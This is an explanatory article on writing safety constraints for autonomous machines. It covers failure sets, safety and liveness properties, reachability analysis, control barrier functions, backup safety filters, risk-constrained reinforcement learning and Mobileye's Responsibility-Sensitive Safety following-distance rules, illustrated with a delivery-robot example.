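# Writing safety constraints for autonomous machines that can harm people, and the limits of defining safety by states

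## What does it mean to write safety as a constraint on states?

Autonomous machines such as driverless cars, drones and service robots choose many of their own movements, some of which can injure people. To prevent this, engineers usually start by describing the machine and its surroundings with a list of values, such as positions, speeds and distances. They mark some combinations of those values as harmful and design the machine so that it never reaches one. The practice has roots in control engineering, where safety has long meant keeping an aircraft or a robot within a fixed set of conditions. It also draws on computer science, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s defined exactly what it means for a program never to do a certain thing.

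### A delivery robot and its states

A delivery robot rolls down a corridor towards a person who is standing still. We can first describe this situation with the gap d between robot and person, in metres, and the robot's approach speed v, in metres per second. Engineers call d and v *state variables*, and the pair (d, v) at one moment is the *state*.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states over time. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second, and its state (distance, speed) is recorded every half second. If the robot drives on, the recorded states are (2, 1), (1.5, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 1), (0, 1). If it brakes from the third reading onwards, slowing by 1 metre per second each second, the last three states are (1, 1), (0.625, 0.5), (0.5, 0), and the robot stops half a metre from the person.

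The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm counts as occurring. Here it is every state with d ≤ 0 and v > 0, meaning the robot touches the person while still moving forward. The first trajectory ends in that set and the second never enters it. Even this small definition involves judgement. It does not count a person leaning on the parked robot (d = 0, v = 0) as a failure, and it treats a gentle nudge and a full-speed crash as equal failures.

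A *safety specification* is the formal statement of what the system must never do. *Autonomous Systems*, a research poster by Sogokon and Suri from Lancaster University, defines it by the states from which the system may start and the states it must never enter. The starting states matter because some make failure unavoidable. A robot that starts 10 centimetres from a person, moving towards them at 2 metres per second, has touched nobody and so is not yet in the failure set, but with brakes like those above, no controller can prevent the collision. The poster's term for the forbidden states is "unsafe", but it helps to keep *unsafe set* for the larger set that includes both the failures and the states from which failure is unavoidable.

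### Safety and liveness

The vocabulary comes from software. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, studied programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all, so he looked for proofs and found that he needed two kinds. One proves a *safety property*, which states that something will not happen. The other proves a *liveness property*, which states that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes messages out. The safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, described both ideas as generalising older questions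 about single programs. Safety generalises the question of whether a program that stops has the right answer, and liveness the question of whether it stops at all.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions of both. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state for ever if the program stops, and they treat a property as a set of such sequences, namely the permitted ones. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. Informally, safety means that some "bad thing" does not happen, and liveness means that a "good thing" eventually does. Formally, P is a safety property if the following holds:

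*For every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that, whatever states follow the first i states of σ, the resulting execution is also outside P.*

So the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. This is why a finite stretch of behaviour is always enough to show a safety violation. Five readings of the robot's first trajectory prove that it broke the rule, even if it then retreats or makes faultless deliveries for a year.

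By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour can be extended to one that lies in P. An example is "the robot eventually delivers the parcel". However long the robot has gone without delivering the parcel, it could still do so later, so no finite record can refute the claim.

Adding a deadline to a requirement can make it a safety property. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives an example about access to computers: "nobody waits for ever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is one. Similarly, "the robot delivers within ten minutes" is a safety property once the state includes a clock, although a late parcel may hurt no one. The technical term describes the form of a requirement, not how serious it is. A requirement that the robot eventually bring a patient her insulin is a liveness property,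 even though breaking it could kill her.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without ever hitting anyone" combines the safety property of never hitting anyone with the liveness property of eventually delivering the parcel. For the general proof, take any property P. Let P′ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution that is either in P or outside P′. The intersection of P′ and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite stretch of execution has a continuation in L. If the stretch has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside P′ and are therefore in L.

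The split matters for robots because a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the safety half but is useless. Schneider observes that forbidding additional behaviour never breaks a safety property, even in the extreme case of forbidding everything.

These definitions don't specify which things are bad. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. Their mathematics requires only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable moment, so it works just as well when the failure set misses the harms people care about.

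### Invariants and temporal logic

The simplest safety property is an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every state the system reaches. For the robot, the invariant is "d > 0 or v ≤ 0", which means that the robot is clear of the person or is not moving forward. An observer can check each state on its own, without remembering earlier ones.

Lamport's method proves an invariant by showing that the condition holds at the start and that any single step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. Such a proof covers infinitely many trajectories without listing them. The robot's condition fails the second requirement. It holds at (0.1, 2), where the robot is still 10 centimetres from the person, but half a second later the robot has hit them. The engineer needs a stronger condition that also excludes states with too little room to brake. Finding it amounts to computing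 the *safe set*, the states from which some way of acting keeps the robot out of the failure set indefinitely.

Other safety properties depend on the past. Suppose the robot must keep its hatch locked until the recipient has typed a code. A state with the hatch open does not show whether anyone typed the code earlier. Lamport's solution is to add a variable, here a yes-or-no entry for "code typed", and he points out that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. However, the designer must know beforehand what the machine will have to remember. The extra variables can also require memory that grows without bound, as in Schneider's example of a rule that a value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values.

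For longer requirements, researchers use *temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It adds a few symbols for time to the ordinary "and" (∧) and "or" (∨).

| Formula | Meaning | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| □(d > 0 ∨ v ≤ 0) | *Always*: at every moment the robot is clear of the person or not moving forward | Safety (an invariant) |
| ◇ delivered | *Eventually*: at some moment the robot has delivered the parcel | Liveness |
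| locked U code | *Until*: the hatch stays locked up to the moment when the recipient types the code, and that moment comes | Safety and liveness together |

The formula in the last row is easy to get wrong because, by Alpern and Schneider's analysis of "until", it combines a prohibition (no unlocking before the code is typed) with a requirement that someone eventually type the code. If the recipient is out and nobody types it, the robot violates the formula even though it has done nothing wrong. A designer who only wants to prevent theft should write the prohibition alone.

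Engineers often attach time intervals to the signs □ (always) and ◇ (eventually). Sogokon and Suri give the formula □[0,∞) dist(ownship, intruder) ≥ d_min for an aircraft that must always keep a minimum distance from another, and (◇[0,T] Target) ∧ (□[0,T] Safe) for a vehicle that must reach its target within time T while staying in safe states. The second pattern, known as *reach-avoid*, combines the task and the safety constraint in one formula.

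### Hazard, harm and risk in engineering standards

Engineers who assess machinery use another set of terms, defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A hazardous event can then cause *harm*, which means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

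In the corridor, the hazard is the robot's moving mass, the hazardous situation is a person standing in its path, the hazardous event might be a brake failure, and the harm might be a broken ankle. A state-based description covers part of this chain. The hazardous situation corresponds roughly to a region of states with small d and positive v, and the failure set corresponds to the moment of contact, near the end of the chain. The pair (d, v) doesn't represent probability or severity.

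The larger difference is that an invariant allows no remaining risk, so one contact in ten million deliveries makes it false. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. On this view every product carries some remaining risk, and the guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody mistakes the name for an assurance.

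In practice the contrast is smaller, because engineers prove invariants about a model of the robot that rests on assumptions about brakes, sensors and people. Those assumptions may fail, so a proof still leaves some risk, which a standard accepts openly. Both approaches also depend on foresight. The guide explains "safe" as protection from *recognized* hazards, so the risk assessment leaves out hazards that nobody has recognised, just as the failure set leaves out harms that nobody foresaw.

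How much risk to tolerate is in dispute. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise all relevant risks. France has therefore opposed a revision of ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, which introduces the term "tolerable risk". IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides from April, explains the objection that manufacturers might treat the draft's flowchart as an opportunity to accept risks they could have reduced. By then, two drafts had received negative votes. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists another draft from July, with a public enquiry until 14 September.

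The regulation also contains a rule that is close to an invariant. The control system of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An engineer can easily write the movement space as a condition on position, but the "task" is much harder to express in state variables.

### What else people mean by safety

Researchers in AI use the word for a wider range of things. In February 2025 a US National Science Foundation workshop, which Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, brought together specialists in control, formal verification and machine learning, and one working group took up the definition of safety. It found no single concise one. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), groups the participants' usages by what the safety is relative to:

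- **System states.** At the concrete end are rules such as a car never exceeding the speed limit or a quadrotor never hitting the ceiling, along with reach-avoid and temporal-logic requirements. This group also includes the absence of outliers and empirical measures such as miles driven without an accident. At the abstract end is "bad things do not happen".
- **Adversaries.** A system is safe if it withstands deliberate disturbance, for instance small changes to an image that would mislead a neural network.
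- **People.** A system can be safe in both of the other senses and still seem unsafe to those around it. Here safety involves explaining what the system will do and where its limits lie, and some participants would call a correct prediction unsafe if the model reached it for the wrong reasons.

The participants agreed that how much harm an action does depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. If the state consists of positions, speeds and the amount of water on the floor, the two spills are identical, and a specification can distinguish them only if the designer has added a variable for whose floor it is. *Science of Safe AI* also lists responding to novel threats that no one has specified in advance as an open challenge for control systems.

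### Why engineers favour the state-based form

Writing safety as a constraint on states is appealing partly because it is precise. Sogokon and Suri quote a traffic rule under which, when a driver changes lanes to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". People can disagree about what counts as "endangered", but not about whether 0.3 is greater than zero. They can still disagree about what the symbols stand for. Schneider warns that a formal ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, including ways buried deep in the system. Similarly, the robot's constraint works only if d is the distance to the nearest part of any person, including a person the sensors have missed.

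Computers can also check a precise condition. Software can scan a log for violations and help to prove that none will occur. For machines whose motion follows differential equations, Sogokon and Suri point to a result that an algorithm can decide whether a system can ever leave a set described by polynomials. The algorithm does not need to solve the equations.

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system step by step and halts it before a violation. Such a monitor can use only the past and present of a single run. It must reject a run that begins badly even if a good ending might follow, and it must reject any bad run after finitely many steps. Every rule it can enforce is therefore a safety property. It cannot enforce rules that compare a run with other possible runs. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends partly on what it would have output in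 other executions. Schneider adds that the analysis is materially the same if the monitor replaces the offending step with an acceptable one instead of halting. Robot designers use the same idea in the *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would take the robot out of the safe set.

However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. It cannot guarantee that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. Similarly, a robot can keep moving after its program stops. Cutting the motor at (0.1, 2) leaves the robot rolling into the person. The monitor has to intervene at the edge of the safe set, while braking can still prevent a collision, rather than wait until the next state would be a failure.

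## How are safe states separated from states that lead to harm?

A safety filter must intervene at the edge of the safe set, so its designer has to work out where that edge is. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose the delivery robot is 1 metre from the person and approaching at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second. It has not hurt anyone yet, but even if it brakes fully now, it will reach the person in about 0.6 seconds, still moving at 1.4 metres per second.

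### The braking distance

Let a be the strongest braking the robot can manage. From speed v it needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. An approaching robot is therefore safe if

*d > v²/(2a).*

With a = 1, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second. If d equals v²/(2a) exactly, the robot stops just as it touches the person. If d is any smaller, a collision is unavoidable.

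*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives the same boundary for a car driving towards a wall. It uses the term "safe set" only for states from which the car can still stop in time.

Not all authors reserve the word "safe" for states from which harm can still be avoided, which can mislead readers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies "safe set" to all states that satisfy the constraint, including those from which a collision is unavoidable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls the failure set the "actual" unsafe set and the larger set around it the "effective" unsafe set.

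Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define a safe set as any set that contains no failures and that the machine can stay inside forever. A robot has many safe sets. One contains all the states in which it stands still without touching anyone, but a robot confined to that set can't deliver anything. Hsu, Hu and Fisac recall prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Engineers therefore want to find the largest safe set, which excludes only the states from which failure is unavoidable.

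### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

School physics gives a formula for the safe set in the corridor example. There is usually no such formula for a drone in gusty wind, so engineers need to compute the safe set from a model of how the drone moves. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for nonlinear motion and for safe sets of any shape.

The method starts with a *margin function* h(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. A typical choice is the distance to the failure set, so for the robot we can take h = d. Each way of acting from state s produces a trajectory with some smallest margin over time, and the value V(s) is the largest of these smallest margins.

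The approaching robot keeps the largest margin by braking fully, and that margin is smallest when it stops, so V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a). With a = 1, V(3, 2) = 1, so the robot can stop with a metre to spare. V(1, 2) = −1 because the model leaves out the impact, and the robot stops a metre past the point of contact. States with V ≥ 0 are safe and states with V < 0 are unsafe, even where h is still positive. Some authors reverse the signs. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) measures violation instead of margin, so a positive value marks an unsafe state.

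To calculate V without a formula, engineers use a recursion:

*V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.*

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. The robot can influence the next state. Suppose it chooses every half second between braking fully and keeping its speed. From (1, 2), braking leads to (0.125, 1.5), which has value −1, and keeping speed leads to (0, 2), which has value −2. The better value is −1 and the present margin is 1, so V(1, 2) = min{1, −1} = −1.

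The computer starts by setting V equal to h at every point on a grid of states. It then applies the recursion repeatedly, and each pass covers one more time step. At (1, 2) the value starts at 1 and then becomes 0.125, −0.5, −0.875 and −1, where it stays. It turns negative on the second pass because the collision is between half a second and a second away. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The grid grows so quickly with each added variable that Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

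Wind, worn brakes and other people's movements are hard to predict, so the method treats them as an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance from an allowed range:

*V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of the min over disturbances of V(next state) }.*

Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where one player steers the first aircraft away and the other steers the second towards it. In the model, the second player can respond instantly to every control input. Wind does not respond this way, but the guarantee must still cover the worst possible gust for whatever the controller does. Planning for the worst case makes a robot more cautious. If its braking can vary between 0.5 and 1 metre per second squared depending on the floor, a robot moving at 2 metres per second must allow 4 metres to stop instead of 2, even when the floor is dry.

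V uses a minimum over time, unlike the usual objective in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a sum of rewards. Good moments can make up for a bad one in a sum, but an hour of wide margins does not raise the minimum of a trajectory that includes a collision. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main difficulty in connecting the two fields.

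Learning V by trial and error also requires changing the recursion, because it is not a contraction, so repeated updates are not guaranteed to settle on the same answer from every starting guess. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. Without disturbances, the new recursion is V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{h(s), max over actions of V(next state)}. The current margin h(s) now always contributes to V, which makes V too optimistic when danger lies ahead. In the half-second version of the corridor, γ = 0.9 gives the state (1, 2) a value of −0.65, which still correctly marks it as unsafe. With γ = 0.5 the value is +0.35, which wrongly marks the state as safe even though a collision is unavoidable.

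Engineers can use V to build a safety filter. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is at least 0 there under the worst disturbance, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces it with the action that has the highest value. Suppose the robot is at (3, 2) and its planner proposes to keep going at the same speed. The next state would be (2, 2), where V = 0, so the filter allows the action. Half a second later, the same proposal would lead to (1, 2), where V = −1, so the filter applies full braking.

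Hsu and colleagues call this the least restrictive filter, because it overrides only actions that would take the machine out of the largest safe set. It also lets the people who write the planner concentrate on deliveries, while others write the filter without needing to know what the robot is delivering. However, if the planner keeps steering the robot towards the person, the controls can switch back and forth between the planner's commands and full braking, which makes the motion erratic.

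### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual. The engineer chooses a function b that is at least 0 on a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays in such a set exactly when b is not decreasing at any point on the edge, where b = 0. This is awkward to use in a controller because the condition applies only at the edge itself. The modern version applies throughout the set and limits how fast b may fall:

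*db/dt ≥ −α·b,* where α is a positive number.

Far from the edge, b is large and may fall quickly, but near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Under this rule, b stays at or above b(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. The general definition replaces α·b with any function of b that is zero at zero and always increasing.

For the delivery robot we can use b = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Let u be the braking that the robot applies, so that v falls at rate u while d falls at rate v. Then

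*db/dt = −v + (v/a)·u.*

The barrier condition becomes −v + (v/a)·u ≥ −α·b, and solving for u gives

*u ≥ a(1 − α·b/v).*

With a = 1 and v = 2, the least braking that the condition allows, in metres per second squared, is:

| Distance d | b | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 (may accelerate) |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three settings require full braking at 2 metres, where the safe set ends. With a small α the robot slows down early and gently, and with a large α it brakes later and harder. The choice affects comfort and speed of delivery, but in the model each setting prevents the collision.

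A filter based on this condition changes the planner's command as little as possible. At 3 metres with α = 1, it raises a proposed braking of 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves a proposal of 0.7 unchanged. If the machine can also steer, the filter looks for the permitted combination of braking and steering closest to the proposed one. For a large class of machines, this search is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

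Finding a suitable b is harder. Setting b = d fails because the rate of change of d is −v whatever the brakes do. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Ames and colleagues describe an extended version for constraints on position that also accounts for how fast the distance is changing.

Familiar rules of thumb can fail too. For automatic cruise control, the same authors use the function D − τ·v, which keeps the distance D to the vehicle ahead at no less than τ seconds of travel at speed v. With τ = 2, a robot moving at 5 metres per second keeps a distance of at least 10 metres. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it could hit a stationary obstacle 10 metres ahead.

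Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition also helps when noise or modelling errors push the system out of the safe set. The condition then requires b, which has become negative, to rise, so the controller drives the system back. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to cover perturbations of the modelled motion. But recovery requires controls strong enough to satisfy the condition outside the set as well, and the robot's brakes are too weak. At 1.9 metres and 2 metres per second, b = −0.1 and, with α = 1, the condition requires braking of 1.05 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can deliver. An engineer should therefore keep the robot some way inside the edge of the safe set.

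Hsu and colleagues note that V is a control barrier function wherever it is smooth enough. For the approaching robot, b and V are the same function. For more complicated machines, the methods for finding b either work only for restricted kinds of motion or become too slow as the number of variables grows.

### Backup manoeuvres

Engineers can avoid calculating the whole safe set if they know one manoeuvre that reliably ends safely. For the robot, this means braking fully and staying put. Kim and colleagues call such a rule a *backup policy*. They require it to bring the machine from all nearby states to a known resting region within a fixed time, without violating the constraint on the way, and then keep it there.

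In *model predictive shielding*, the filter simulates the proposed action for one control step, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated machine reaches the resting region safely, the filter allows the action. If not, it carries out the backup manoeuvre, which the previous check has shown to work from the present state. So if the first check succeeds and the simulation is accurate, the machine can always reach the resting region safely.

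This method can override a safe plan because it only checks whether the backup would work. Suppose the person is standing just beyond the entrance to an empty side corridor, and the robot plans to turn into it at 2 metres per second. Once the robot is less than 2 metres from the person, it can no longer stop in time by braking in a straight line, so the filter overrides the plan even though the turn would have been safe. Another filter, *gatekeeper*, also checks whether the robot could switch to the backup later. It can allow the turn because the robot could brake afterwards in the side corridor. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the planner's plan in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

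Fighter aircraft already carry a filter of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually compares the path the aircraft would take in this one recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain, and takes over when that path is about to meet the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the same arrangement works whether the filter supervises a pilot or a program too complex to verify. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies it to racing drivers, with a filter designed to alter their actions as little as possible.

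The designers of the F-16 system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. A filter that intervenes too often soon gets switched off, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. They also barred the system from acting during landings and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be dangerous.

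### Limits on average cost

Reachability and barrier functions impose constraints that the machine must never violate. Reinforcement learning researchers often use a softer constraint, formulated as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the machine receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. It must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a widely cited algorithm for this problem. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the cost can be 1 in unsafe states and 0 otherwise, or can vary with the situation.

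Unlike a failure set, a cost can reflect how severe a harm is. The expected cost then combines probability with severity, much as the engineering standards' definition of risk does. But a limit on the average cost can allow rare, severe harms. Suppose the limit is 0.01 per delivery, a light bump costs 1 and a severe injury costs 1,000. Policy A lightly bumps someone in one delivery out of 100, while policy B causes no light bumps but severely injures someone in one delivery out of 100,000. Both policies have an average cost of 0.01, so both are acceptable. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day under policy B will severely injure someone every ten days on average.

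The usual formula also discounts later costs, which can make the problem worse. If a robot takes ten steps a second and each step's cost counts for 1% less than the one before, an injury one minute into the delivery counts for only about 0.24% of its full cost. A severe injury with a cost of 1,000 then adds only about 2.4 to the total.

Researchers have proposed limits that give more weight to bad outcomes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compares three of them. One limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. Another limits the average cost of the worst cases, called *conditional value-at-risk*. The third, the paper's own method, uses Cantelli's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold using only the mean and variance of the cost. The table applies these measures to policies A and B without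 discounting, with a cost threshold of 5 and a permitted probability of 0.001.

| Measure (and limit) | Policy A: light bumps | Policy B: severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (at most 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the cost exceeds 5 (at most 0.001) | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of deliveries (at most 5) | 1 | 10 |
| Cantelli's bound on the probability of exceeding 5 (at most 0.001) | 0.0004 | 0.29 |

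The limit on probability still accepts policy B, because the injuries are rarer than the limit and it ignores their severity. The other two measures reject policy B. Cantelli's bound does so because it is very pessimistic. The true probability is 0.00001, but a policy with the same mean and variance could have a far higher one.

Tangri and Calliess found that only their method reliably satisfied the probability limit in all three of their test environments, and that estimates based on the other two measures became unstable when the permitted probability was small. However, all these methods estimate costs from sampled behaviour. In 10,000 practice deliveries, policy B has about a 90% chance of causing no severe injury. If none occurs, the measured mean and variance would both be zero, and policy B would appear perfectly safe.

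Other methods come closer to a hard constraint. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists several, including limits on the worst cost in any single state and filters that replace forbidden actions. Another method keeps the total cost within its limit with probability 1 by adding the remaining "safety budget" to the state, so that the machine can account for the cost already incurred. An ordinary limit on expected cost also becomes a hard constraint if the designer sets it to zero and costs are never negative, because the expected cost can then be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero. However, no finite number of trials can confirm that the expected cost is exactly zero.

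The appropriate kind of requirement depends on what can go wrong. Hsu and colleagues accept failures in a robot vacuum cleaner if they are rare enough. They are more wary of statistical guarantees for driverless cars, because the worst events are often so unlikely that a statistical assessment misses them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all the filters with hard constraints described above. If the machine starts in a state from which its fallback passes the filter's check, and every disturbance stays within the assumed range, then the machine never enters the failure set, whatever the planner proposes. The theorem assumes a good deal about the rest of the system and its environment, but nothing about the planner, which could be an untested neural network.

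The model of the robot's motion must be correct, or its error must stay within a known bound. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 1 metre per second squared, but a wet floor reduces it to 0.8. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and begins to brake 2 metres from a person, which the filter calculates as the edge of the safe set, it hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates from it significantly. The model must also account for what happens between checks. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in half a second, so a filter that checks the robot's state only every half-second could miss a collision in between.

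The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the distance sensor reads 2 metres when the person is 1.7 metres away, the robot brakes too late and hits them at about 0.8 metres per second. One remedy is to require safety in every state consistent with the measurements. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter of this kind for a robot in a building it has not yet mapped. The filter treats all unseen space as possibly occupied and allows only actions after which the robot can still stop within space it has seen to be free. Their proof assumes that the surroundings don't move. Some researchers now build filters on states that a neural network computes from camera images, where it is harder to say what a bounded error would mean.

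Faulty measurements can make the filter itself dangerous. The designers of the F-16 system had to ensure that a failed navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a filter must meet its control deadlines, use recent measurements and have a fallback for when its optimisation finds no solution.

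Engineers can allow for known errors by adding distance. If braking may be as weak as 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, instead of 2. A sensor that may overstate the distance by 0.3 metres adds another 0.3 metres, and brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond add 0.4, for a total of 3.2 metres. The robot will be slower in narrow corridors, and the guarantee covers only errors within these limits.

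Finally, the failure set must be correct, because extra distance cannot make up for a harm that the set leaves out. If the set omits falling loads, a robot can brake hard to avoid one person and topple its load onto another without leaving its safe set, and the theorem still holds. Hsu and colleagues reject the common objection that such theorems promise "absolute safety". In their view, a guarantee states the conditions under which a machine will not experience a *specified* class of failures, and those conditions are part of its *operational design domain*, the circumstances it was designed for.

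## How are the rules for real vehicles and robots written?

A safety filter's guarantee holds only while other people and vehicles behave within an assumed range, and that range is hard to choose on a public road. If a car had to allow for everything other road users could physically do, it could not drive at all. In the middle lane of a motorway, no manoeuvre guarantees that it will avoid a collision if the cars on either side swerve towards it. Engineers therefore have to decide which behaviour to plan for.

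### Following distance for cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules are based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

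They also wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles driven. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. Showing that a driverless car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software.

The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and in the worst case accelerates during that time. It then brakes at no less than some minimum rate until it stops. The gap must be at least

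*d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f),*

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r is the least braking it will then apply, and b_f is the most the front car will apply. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, in the form v²/(2a) familiar from the delivery robot, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

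Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of at least 4 for the rear car and at most 8 for the front car. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, by which time it is moving at 21 metres per second, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

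| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 65.4 m |

A car can crash if its designers overestimate how hard it can brake. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 22 metres because its designers assumed it could brake at 6 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 4, it can hit the stationary front car at about 12 metres per second.

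In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. This warning triggers a *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car neither brakes harder than b_f nor reverses. Each dangerous episode begins at the edge of the safe distance, where the proper response can still prevent a collision, and ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped.

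Assigning responsibility to the rear car also makes the rule easier to compute. Each neighbouring vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest one. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

When two cars approach each other in one lane, the rule requires both to brake and the car on the wrong side to brake harder. The state must therefore record which way the lane runs, as well as distance and speed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal proofs of both this rule and the rule for one car following another. It treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must come to a full stop before it changes direction.

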